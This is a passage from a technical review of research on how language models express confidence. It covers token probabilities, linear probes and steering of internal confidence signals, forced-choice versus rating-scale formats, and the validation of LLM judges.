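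This explanation accounts for confident wording better than for extreme token probabilities. A preference for "I am certain" over "I think" would not obviously lead a model to put 99% on the letter A. It also does not easily explain why tuning improved the numbers that models stated in the census study. Retraining with the corrected reward model that Leng and colleagues have proposed would test the explanation more directly than examining the scorer's preference alone.

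Xiao and colleagues proposed a second mechanism, "preference collapse", in which training towards the answer people prefer makes a model neglect the alternatives, including ones that may be correct, so probability concentrates on one option. This fits the token probabilities better than the first mechanism does. It also resembles the argument that scoring by accuracy rewards a model for always predicting the more likely outcome. Grading answers only as right or wrong would also concentrate probability on one option. These mechanisms could be operating together, and none of the comparisons between base and tuned models can separate them.

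### Stated confidence or token probability

Stated numbers did better than token probabilities in the census study, but results from studies of exam questions are less consistent. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five small models answered difficult questions with ten options and got 16% to 29% right. Their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and token probability was better calibrated for all five. On four easier benchmarks, neither measure was consistently better. The hard-easy effect would produce this pattern if stated confidence stays high whatever the question.

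Michael and colleagues found that stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probability for GPT-4o and two Llama models. However, those models wrote out some reasoning first, and, as explained earlier, reasoning that already names the answer pushes the answer's token probability close to 100%. Training may also matter, since *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that stated confidence is usually less reliable than token probability in models trained with reinforcement learning.

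Kim and Kang, who showed how much the preceding text affects token probability, also tested what affects a model's stated confidence. They supplied an answer and had the model write only the probability that it was correct. On average, a correct answer received 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. The two received the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer received more in 22%. Replacing one accepted name for a correct answer with another changed the confidence by 11.4 points, about twice the average gap between correct and wrong answers.

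## Measurements of uncertainty inside the model

When a model states the same confidence in a right answer and a wrong one, it may have no better estimate of whether each is correct, or it may compute a better estimate that doesn't affect the confidence it states. Researchers try to tell these possibilities apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

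### How a linear probe works

A language model represents every token as a list of numbers at each layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each list contains 4,096 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from one of these lists.

Suppose researchers want to know whether activations indicate that an answer is right. They ask the model 3,000 questions, save the activations at the end of each answer, and mark the answer right or wrong. Using 2,000 of the questions, they fit one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual formula:

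$$P(\text{right} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h} + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{w}$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. The probe's estimate rises as the activations move in the direction defined by $\mathbf{w}$. The model itself doesn't change.

The researchers then test the probe on the other 1,000 questions. With 4,096 weights and 2,000 examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly by chance, so only the held-out score is informative. They also shuffle the right and wrong marks and fit a new probe. Its held-out AUROC should be about 0.5, and a much higher score would point to a flaw in the test.

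A probe can pass both checks without detecting uncertainty. If a model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe could do well just by recognizing the topic. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), a baseline that used only the prompt explained much of the early probe signal on recall questions. The training questions must also include some that the model gets wrong. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe trained only on easy or memorized questions will not learn to detect uncertainty.

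### Grades of clinical evidence

Most probes test for a yes-or-no property, such as whether an answer is right. Evidence grades in medicine offer a way to test for a graded judgment. Two treatments may both appear to work, even though several large randomized trials support one and a single small study supports the other. The GRADE system, which many guideline writers use, has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at "high", and assessors lower the grade for problems such as flaws in a trial that could bias its result.

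In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) looked for such grades in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including general, medical and reasoning models such as Qwen3, MedGemma 27B and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1. The dataset contained 20,611 short clinical claims, each with one of four grades. Tayebi Arasteh trained a probe for each model on 14,425 claims and tested it on 3,093 others. Each model also stated a grade for each test claim, first without examples and then after seeing two examples of each grade.

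| Method | Accuracy | Rank correlation with the assigned grade |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (median model) | 47.1% | 0.342 |
| Stated grade, no examples (median model) | 22.2% | −0.034 |
| Stated grade, eight examples (median model) | 21.8% | 0.075 |
| Guessing at random | 25% | 0 |
| Always answering "low" | 48.5% | undefined |

Six models gave no usable grades without examples, so the second row omits them. The probes' median AUROC, averaged over the four grades, was 0.718, compared with 0.448 after shuffling the labels. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models contain an ordered signal of evidence strength that they do not express.

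The accuracy figures are weak support for this. Nearly half of the test claims were "low", so always answering "low" would have beaten the typical probe. A model that always answered "high" would have been right 2.5% of the time, so a score of 22% may mainly reflect which labels a model gives most often. The probes still did much better on rank correlation, which is a fairer comparison.

But the probe had learned from 14,425 labeled claims, while the models saw at most eight. This difference matters more because most of the labels did not follow a standard that the models could have learned elsewhere. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of trial reports with an automated estimate of each trial's risk of bias. The best quarter of the trials in the collection received the grade "moderate", the middle half "low" and the worst quarter "very low".

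The models saw only a short statement of each trial's findings, typically 22 words long. One statement, graded "very low", was that polished surfaces were rougher than glazed ones by an insignificant amount. No expert could tell from that sentence which quarter of the collection the trial was in. A model that followed GRADE and started a randomized trial at "high" would have been wrong every time, because no Trialstreamer claim had that grade.

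Of the 513 "high" claims, 395 describe medical practices that a later trial overturned, but the label refers to the evidence before that trial. One reports that lockable containers did not reduce pesticide poisoning in rural Sri Lanka, and describes this as a reversal. A model that rated the evidence for the containers as weak would have been marked wrong. These texts were also about six times as long as the Trialstreamer claims, so a probe could identify them by length without assessing the evidence.

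Tayebi Arasteh ran controls for some of these problems and reports that the signal was largely lexical. A classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in a claim had an AUROC of 0.789, higher than any model's probe, and adding the activations made it worse. When all the claims came from one source, the probes' median AUROC fell to 0.599. The best probe belonged to the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, which would be strange if the probes measured an understanding of evidence.

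The probes also failed to transfer between grading systems. Tayebi Arasteh trained them on two of three systems (Trialstreamer and those of two US task forces on prevention) and tested them on the third. The average AUROC was 0.52, no better than with shuffled labels. The test was hard because holding out Trialstreamer left at most 346 claims for training, and because the task forces grade whole bodies of evidence rather than single trials. Still, the results don't suggest a general representation of evidence strength.

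The wording of a claim gave some indication of its grade, but the models' stated grades reflected almost none of that information, even after eight examples. A word-based classifier would have been a better way to find weakly supported claims in this collection than asking one of these models. The study does not establish that the models had assessed the evidence internally and failed to report that assessment.

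### A model's own accuracy and its stated confidence

A model's own accuracy is a fairer target for a probe, because the label depends on what the model does and not on somebody's grading rule. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B answer every question 50 times. They trained a probe to predict the share of correct answers from activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy after they grouped questions into bins.

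They trained a second probe to predict the confidence a model stated when asked only to rate its chances. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) stayed below 0.04 at every layer.

That number alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about $\pm 1/\sqrt{4096}$, or ±0.016, and very different sets of weights can predict the same thing. Miao and Ungar therefore ran a stronger test. When they removed ten directions that predicted accuracy from the activations, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. When they instead removed ten directions that predicted stated confidence, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. The confidence a model states therefore seems to depend mostly on something other than its chance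 of being right.

Miao and Ungar also report that solving a problem interferes with rating confidence in it. They computed the difference in average activations between high and low confidence, and between high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, the two differences pointed in somewhat similar directions, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26. When it asked for a rating and then a solution, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Their name for this, "reasoning contamination", is misleading because they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could have caused the reversal. The instruction to solve the problem may have caused it instead.

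To find out whether the confidence direction affects what a model writes, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

The vector $\mathbf{v}$ came from comparing the model's activations when it stated high and low confidence on the same question. The model gave these different answers under different instructions, some of which told it to assume it was probably wrong. $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Llama's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at $\alpha = -0.75$ and 86% at $\alpha = 0.75$.

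Miao and Ungar then used this control to correct the stated numbers. If the accuracy probe estimated a 40% chance of success, they chose the strength that on average made the model state 40%. The ECE on MATH fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. This narrows the gap between the probe's estimate and the stated number, but the extra information comes from the probe, so a developer with access to the activations could display the probe's estimate instead.

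The remaining objection is that the probe learned from labeled answers, while the model's stated confidence did not. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), Gemma 3 4B answered 1,000 trivia questions and gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of them. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, compared with 0.805 for a probe trained on 2,000 other questions. The entropy of the first token, which measures how widely the model spreads its token probabilities, reached 0.701 without using labels. So part of the gap between internal measurements and stated confidence remains even without a trained probe.

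Cacioli also trained the model itself on those 2,000 questions. The model sampled ten answers to each question, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence it was trained to state. This raised the AUROC of its stated confidence on the test questions to 0.774, not far below the probe's. Most of the probe's advantage therefore seems to come from training on labeled answers, which can also improve stated confidence.

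The result needs replication. Cacioli's original plan, which left out questions the model usually got wrong, failed because nearly all the remaining examples called for high confidence. The successful version was added later, and it lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The trained model also almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. It was right on 22% of the answers it rated at 5% and 77% of those it rated at 95%, so it could tell strong answers from weak ones but exaggerated the difference.

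### When a model computes its confidence

Although stated confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found evidence that models don't simply make up a number when asked for one. They worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. The activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so those at the line break could not reflect the request.

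Even so, changing the activations at the line break changed the rating. The researchers replaced the line-break activations for a question the model had answered confidently with those from one it had answered with low confidence. The model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were the same. Activations from another question it had answered confidently had much less effect.

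In another test, they stopped the final token of the request from drawing directly on the question and answer. The rating changed in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control condition. When they blocked access to the line break instead, the rating changed in about 21% of cases. The model apparently computed a confidence signal right after the answer and retrieved it later. The effect is modest, and the researchers accept that other pathways probably contribute.

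This signal contained information beyond the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the signal as a richer evaluation of the answer, but stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the answer's average token probability did (AUROC of 0.71 versus 0.75).

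The main experiments prevented the model from reasoning before it gave a rating. The results were similar in Qwen 2.5 7B and, for most tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B. In Magistral, disrupting the line break alone had little effect, apparently because tokens throughout the reasoning trace also carried information about confidence.

### Whether internal confidence affects decisions

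A probe can find information that the model doesn't use in its answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small Qwen and Llama models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of one step with a wrong number. Probes detected the inserted error with an AUROC of at least 0.98, but the same probes could not predict whether it would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. When asked for their confidence, the models gave only the lowest and highest ratings, and answers with the lowest rating were wrong about as often as those with the highest. These models solved fewer than a third of the problems even without an inserted error, so stronger models might make better use of the information.

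Showing that a model uses a signal requires an intervention. In the clinical study, steering six models along the direction for evidence grades changed their expressed certainty no more than steering them in a random direction. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) reported a different result for a diffusion language model, which fills in a passage over several rounds instead of writing one token after another. Moving the model's activations along a direction for correctness changed how strongly it endorsed its own answer, far more than random changes did. But the probe that supplied this direction was trained on mathematics problems and added almost nothing on science questions until the researchers retrained it.

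The most direct test of a decision is the abstention experiments described earlier, in which models could decline to answer difficult factual questions. Gemma 3 27B abstained on 28% of questions without steering. It abstained on 66.5% when Kumaran and colleagues steered it strongly towards low confidence, and on 7% when they steered it strongly towards high confidence.

The steering shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but that signal may not represent a belief about being right. The researchers built the vector by comparing questions on which the model strongly preferred an answer to abstaining with questions on which its preference was weak. Adding this vector could simply increase the model's tendency to answer. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which is nearly the same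 thing as the abstention it is meant to explain.

The part of the study without steering gives better evidence that confidence matters. GPT-4o's token probabilities, measured before it had the option to abstain, predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty did. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict abstention even after accounting for token probability, although token probability was better at identifying wrong answers.

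The internal signal that guided Gemma's decisions about whether to answer predicted accuracy poorly. When steered most strongly towards low confidence, the model answered only a third of the questions, presumably those on which it was most confident, and got 59% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 54% of those right. A probe on the activations just before the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. Reporting the internal signal better would therefore not have helped a user much on these questions.

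The two studies led by Kumaran also differ on where confidence first appears. Changing the activations just before the answer did not affect stated confidence on open trivia questions, but activations at that point explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence on multiple-choice questions. This may be because a model given a multiple-choice question has already processed the possible answers by then.

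In these studies, activations contained information about accuracy or confidence that a single token probability or stated number did not fully convey, though the amount varied widely. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of only 0.086 between stated confidence and the other signals. In Gemma 3 27B, however, stated confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers almost as well as token probability did.

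All the probing and steering used open models, because outsiders can't read the activations of closed ones, and none of the models had more than 70 billion parameters. The evidence for GPT-4o is only behavioral, and there is none here for the leading models of late 2026. None of these experiments gave a model evidence that made a claim 62% likely and then checked for an internal estimate near 62%, so they also leave the supplier question open. LifeEval would suit such a test because its probabilities are known.

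## Experiments with forced choice and rating scales

If a format accepts only "yes" or "no", a user cannot see a 62% chance even when the model has computed one. Researchers have measured the effect of the format by asking a model the same question with a scale and with two options, then comparing the answers. They have done this with models that answer surveys and models that grade the work of other systems.

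### The same statements in two formats

In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025) had five models from 2024 play survey respondents: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-V3. Each prompt gave details about a person, such as age, education and political views, and one of 210 statements, for example "Abortion should be a legal option". The model answered as that person, either with a rating from 0 (complete opposition) to 10 (complete support) or with a yes or no.

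To compare the formats, the researchers counted ratings above 5 as support and ratings below 5 as opposition, and randomly assigned each 5 to one or the other. They also replaced "yes" and "no" with digits, in case the models favored one of the words.

| Format | Supporting answers |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10, split at 5 | 74.5% |
| Yes or no | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% |
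| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% |

Splitting the ratings at the midpoint cannot explain the drop, because the first row already includes that split. The models seem to have written "yes" only when their support was more than mild. The researchers' fitted statistical model predicts that a statement with an average rating of exactly 5 would get a supporting answer only about 27% of the time in the digit formats. The choice of digit may have mattered a little, since support was seven points higher when 1 meant support. Averaging the two digit versions cancels any such preference and gives 62.2% support, still 12 points below the figure from the ratings.

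Value statements have no answer key, so this experiment can't show which format is closer to the truth. A model might write 6 for a person who hardly cares, and the ratings would then overstate support. The gap also doesn't simply copy human habits. Lu and colleagues cite a survey of Honduran households in which people showed the opposite pattern and were 13% more likely to say yes in a binary format than on a continuous scale.

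The second experiment used 213 news headlines that people had already rated for sentiment. The models either rated each headline from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) or chose between two labels. When ratings in the upper half of the scale were counted as positive, 39.9% of the ratings were positive. With the arbitrary letters K and L as labels, the share fell to 24.6%. The models answered yes to "is this headline positive?" 23.2% of the time. When the question was "is this headline negative?", 59.3% of their answers were no, which counted as positive.

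The models denied that a headline was positive in 76.8% of cases and that it was negative in 59.3%. These add up to 136%, so the models denied both in at least 36% of cases. The researchers interpret this as a preference for the word "no". Some of the double denials may be sensible, however, because many headlines are neither positive nor negative. The prompt told the models to use "no" for the opposite sentiment, but a model that took the question in its ordinary sense would answer "no" both times for a neutral headline, and the format had no neutral option.

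The researchers judged the models' answers against the human ratings. The models' ratings had no clear overall bias, but their binary answers were too negative. Both estimates are imprecise because they come from only five models, and the 95% interval for the binary bias barely excludes zero.

### Surveys that allow a model to have no preference

Early questionnaires for models often left out neutral answers. Röttger and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined the Political Compass Test as a typical case. This online quiz has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", and four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A weighted sum of the answers places the respondent on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

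Researchers still use the test. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that fixed choices miss much of what open-ended answers would contain, but defends them as a consistent way to compare millions of responses when longer answers would require too many resources. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a more careful version that averages the token probabilities over two orders of the options to reduce the effect of an option's position. But the official scoring takes one answer per statement, so the procedure keeps only the most probable answer. A model that puts 40% on "agree" and 35% on "disagree" therefore gets the same score as one that puts 99% on "agree".

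The lack of a neutral option matters more when a model is asked whose life is worth saving. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described two outcomes to a model and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes swapped and calculated a scale of preferences from how often the model chose each outcome. GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on nationality.

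In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o and the same countries on two rating scales. On the four-point scale, which had no neutral option, the model again favored some countries over others. The five-point scale added "No preference" in the middle, and GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

The model's preferences may not have been purely an artifact of the format. GPT-4o may have had no preference, or its training may have taught it to avoid ranking lives whenever it can. "No preference" is also a categorical verdict, and it doesn't distinguish a model that leans slightly towards one country from one that doesn't lean at all. The five-point scale is the better test of whether a model will volunteer a ranking, while the four-point scale is closer to a situation where a model has to favor somebody, such as when it is asked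 to allocate scarce medicine.

Models can give extreme answers even when a scale has a neutral midpoint. Khan and colleagues had models use five-point scales either to rate cover letters separately or to state a preference between two. The separate ratings clustered near neutral, while the preferences were more spread out and more often extreme.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested neutral options on a larger scale, with 24 models. They first asked each model which of two values, such as truthfulness and privacy, it considered more important. They then gave it concrete dilemmas and asked it to choose between two actions that served different values. In the expanded format, the model could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". These neutral answers made up between 48.2% and 100% of each model's responses to the abstract questions about values.

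The researchers ranked 16 values by each model's abstract answers and again by its choices in the dilemmas, then correlated the two rankings. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation was about 0.2 when both the abstract questions and the dilemmas forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed neutral answers and the researchers left those answers out. The forced answers evidently mixed weak or arbitrary preferences with firm ones, and the firm ones predicted the model's choices much better.

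When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models. That result is weak evidence about whether the models act on their values, because the rankings used only decisive answers. A model that stayed neutral in 98% of the 3,000 dilemmas gave only 60 decisive answers from which to rank 16 values.

"Depends" is often the best answer to an abstract question about truthfulness and privacy. It is less helpful when a dilemma already gives the circumstances, because someone still has to act. A neutral answer can therefore mean indifference, missing information or reluctance to commit, and the test cannot distinguish between them.

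*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (September 2026) sets out a design for testing how models handle indifference. The prompt describes a user and states that the user is indifferent between two options, such as vivid and muted finishes. The model then has to report what the description says, choose one option for the user, or choose from a menu that includes indifference. If a model reports the indifference correctly but picks the vivid finish every time it has to choose one, the forced choice has hidden indifference that the model could have reported.

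### What forced choice hides about a judge

Developers also use language models to grade other models' output, such as deciding whether a reply is toxic or a summary is accurate. They usually check such an LLM judge by comparing its labels with people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this check can give badly wrong results when an item has more than one reasonable label.

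A comment may be toxic in one context and friendly teasing in another, or the instructions may define "toxic" too loosely to settle the case. A single rater can then find both labels reasonable, which distinguishes these cases from ordinary disagreement. They also differ from the supplier question, which has a clear meaning and an unknown answer, because a rater can know everything relevant about a comment and still be torn over which label to choose.

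The researchers distinguish a rater's response set, which contains every label the rater considers reasonable, from the one label the rater gives under forced choice. For a yes-or-no question, let $a$ be the share of raters who accept only "yes", $b$ the share who accept both labels, and $f$ the chance that a torn rater picks "yes". Then

$$P(\text{"yes" under forced choice}) = a + fb, \qquad P(\text{"yes" is reasonable}) = a + b.$$

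Suppose the question is whether a comment is toxic. Among human raters, 60% find both labels reasonable and 40% accept only "no". If the raters who find both reasonable pick "yes" 10% of the time, the share of "yes" labels is $0.1 \times 60\%$, or 6%. Judge A, sampled many times, accepts both labels as often as the human raters do, and only "no" otherwise, but it picks "yes" in 90% of the samples where it accepts both, so its share is 54%. Judge B accepts only "yes" in 6% of samples and only "no" in the rest, so its share is 6%, the same as the human raters', even though it never accepts both labels.

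| Rater | Finds both reasonable | Picks "yes" when torn | Says "yes" under forced choice | Majority label | Finds "yes" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 10% | 6% | No | 60% |
| Judge A | 60% | 90% | 54% | Yes | 60% |
| Judge B | 0% | n/a | 6% | No | 6% |

A developer who compares forced-choice labels would choose judge B, which seems to match people perfectly. Suppose a children's website removes any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. This comment should be removed according to the human response sets, but only judge A would remove it.

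No statistical method can repair this from the forced labels alone. The 6% gives one equation with three unknowns, $a$, $b$ and $f$, so infinitely many combinations satisfy it. Guerdan and colleagues prove more generally that an evaluator can recover the response sets from forced choices only if the task has a separate option for every possible response set. A yes-or-no question has three possible sets, so adding "maybe", with an instruction to use it whenever both labels are reasonable, would be enough. A five-point scale has $2^5 - 1 = 31$ possible sets, far too many to list as options, so the researchers would instead ask raters to mark every score they consider reasonable.

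Response sets also let whoever uses the labels choose the cutoff, much as Jeffrey wanted scientists to leave decisions to the people who act on their findings. A forum for political debate might keep a comment that the children's website removes. But response sets are coarser than probabilities. A rater who leans 90 to 10 towards "not toxic" and one who is evenly split may each mark both labels as reasonable.

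### How often the wrong judge wins

The first version of the study tested the idea on toxicity ratings of online comments. The existing human labels came from forced choices, so the researchers did not know which other labels raters would have accepted. They used $\beta$ for the chance that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, 94% of people said "no" and 54% of all people said "no" but also accepted "yes", so $\beta$ is 54/94, or about 0.57.

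Comparing majority labels ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best judge at every value of $\beta$. This ranking was correct when $\beta$ was zero. When $\beta$ was 0.3 or more, Mistral Small matched people's keep-or-remove decisions better, and at 0.3 choosing Claude reduced the consistency of those decisions by 34.5%.

Even a small $\beta$ changed how toxic the collection appeared. Raising it from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic at a cutoff of one half. If a share $t$ of raters chose "toxic", the share who would accept that label is

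$$t + \beta(1 - t).$$

With $\beta = 0.05$, this reaches one half when $t$ is 47.4%, so raters had split almost evenly on the comments that changed category. In a later version, the researchers said they had deliberately sampled comments on which raters disagreed, so the effect would probably be smaller in an ordinary comment section.

That later version extended the test to 11 rating tasks, including factual accuracy and the fluency of summaries, and to eight models, which newer ones have all since replaced. The researchers gave each judge both formats, so they could observe how the judges resolved their doubts. On the fluency task, the judges' own values of $\beta$ ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. Because models differ this much, people and any given model are unlikely to resolve doubtful cases alike. The final version, which Guerdan and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, covers nine models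 and reports that forced-choice validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one their method selects.

The 31% figure is a worst case that depends on human response sets the researchers constructed from assumed values of $\beta$. They argue that a $\beta$ of 0.3 is plausible for toxicity because the two judges closest to human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44. This evidence is indirect, since a model can agree with people's labels for other reasons. Asking the human raters to mark every reasonable label would have settled the question.

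The researchers propose collecting ratings in both formats for a small part of a dataset. In their simulations, a small sample of such items was enough to estimate how raters resolve doubt, and it selected judges almost as well as complete response sets did. Where only forced labels exist, they suggest comparing the full distributions of human and judge labels instead of the majority labels. They recommend the Kullback-Leibler divergence for this comparison. Its result depends on which distribution comes first, and the main text and an appendix give conflicting accounts of which order works better.

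Even this study converted the 1-to-5 ratings from one of its sources to yes or no, counting 4 and 5 as yes, because eight ratings per item were too few to estimate 31 response sets.

### Is a shorter scale better?

A scale from 0 to 100 allows finer judgments than yes or no, but a judge may not use so many values consistently. For *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2.

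They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. It equals 1 when two sets of scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one rater is consistently more generous. Suppose a model always gives one point more than people do, and the human scores have a standard deviation of one point. The ordinary correlation is 1, but with many items the ICC is

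$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + d^2/2} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/2} \approx 0.67,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $d$ the constant difference. The table gives the ICC between the average human score and the average model score.

| Items | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
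| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Quality of summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended chat answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Agreement was highest overall on the 0–5 scale, but Li and colleagues caution that the best scale can depend on the benchmark and call for checks on each task. The ICC was only 0.013 higher than on the 0–100 scale. With 150 items, an ICC near 0.85 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, which is larger than that gap, although using the same items on each scale makes the comparison somewhat more precise. Each benchmark has only 25 items, and in two of the six, agreement was higher on a longer scale.

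The experiment also tested the scale's range, not its coarseness, because raters could use fractions such as 3.7 out of 5, which is as precise as 74 out of 100. If fewer steps helped, the 0–10 scale should have done better than the 0–100 scale, but it did worse. Perhaps people and models have seen more five-point ratings and share a sense of what a 4 means.

The choice of benchmark mattered far more than the scale. The kind of judgment also mattered when researchers compared each model's own scores across the three scales. After converting all the scores to a common range, they found an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for chat answers. For the small Mistral 7B, the ICC on chat answers was only 0.48. A model whose scores came from a fixed internal estimate would have given nearly the same result on every scale.

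A short scale can still be reasonable. In the earlier calculation, five equal bands added an average of only 0.0033 to the Brier score, so even a modest gain in consistency could make up for the lost detail. The same argument does not apply to two options, where the average increase was at least six times as large.

### Relevance labels with two or four grades

*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a two-label scale with a four-label one for judging search results. Four small open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen3-8B, judged whether passages answered search queries. On the first scale, they labelled each passage relevant or not relevant. On the second, they labelled it non-relevant (0), related (1), highly relevant (2) or perfectly relevant (3). Human assessors had already graded the same passages on the four-label scale.

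The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}.$$

Kappa was lower with four grades for every model on both collections of queries. For Qwen3-8B, the best model on both, kappa fell from 0.421 to 0.215 on one collection and from 0.338 to 0.235 on the other.

This result is weaker support for binary labels than it looks, because kappa counts a 2 in place of a 3 as a complete miss. Suppose all four grades are equally common, and a judge always knows whether a passage belongs in the top half but guesses between the two grades within that half. The judge matches the human grade half the time, compared with a quarter by chance, so kappa is $(0.50 - 0.25)/0.75$, or 0.33. Merging the grades within each half into one label raises kappa to 1, although the judge's answers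 contain no more information than before.

Another result in the study favors the four-grade scale. When the researchers converted the graded labels to binary ones, counting 2 and 3 as relevant, the models overrated fewer passages than when they answered the binary question directly. One explanation is that the four-grade scale defined the boundary between relevant and non-relevant. Under the official rule, a passage that is merely "related" is not relevant, but a model that sees only the words "relevant" and "non-relevant" might well label it relevant.

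Asking a yes-or-no question produced more positive answers here than splitting a rating into yes and no, the reverse of the shift in the value survey. A user therefore can't correct for the binary format by assuming that models always say no too readily.

Token probabilities would not have recovered the lost information about the degree of support. In the binary format, every model's average confidence was above 95% for both correct and incorrect labels. The pattern was similar with four grades. On one collection, Qwen3-8B's average confidence was 97.7% when it correctly judged a passage relevant and 97.6% when it incorrectly judged one relevant.

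In a third format, the models were given two passages and had to choose the more relevant one. Yu and colleagues asked each question twice, reversing the order of the passages the second time. The models chose different passages the two times on 24% to 45% of pairs, depending on the model and collection, and in about three quarters of these cases they were more than 95% confident both times. When a model chose the same passage both times, it was right in roughly 85% to 93% of cases.

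The researchers learned more from comparing two forced answers than from either one alone. Consistent answers were fairly trustworthy, while a contradiction suggested that the model could not tell the passages apart. The researchers count contradictions as ties, which is practical, but a model that favors whichever passage comes first would also contradict itself, even if it had not judged the two to be equal.

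### Adding up yes-or-no answers

A checklist replaces the question "Is this a good summary?" with many narrower ones, such as whether the summary names the main finding, gives the sample size and avoids adding facts. Li and colleagues mention checklist methods, including one by Wei and colleagues (2025), that aim to make LLM judges more robust and closer to human opinion.

Ten yes-or-no questions give eleven possible total scores. Suppose one summary truly meets nine of ten requirements and another meets six. A single verdict that requires meeting at least five would pass both. If a judge instead answers each question separately, with an independent 10% chance of error on each, the average totals will be 8.2 and 5.8, and the better summary will get the higher total about 92% of the time. Similarly, the 62 forced answers in the Political Compass Test can place a model at many points along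 an axis, although no single answer expresses a degree of certainty.

Adding up answers removes only errors that differ from one question to the next. A judge that misreads the study's sample size may wrongly answer every question that depends on that number. A general tendency to say no would also bias the total, unless "no" raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others.

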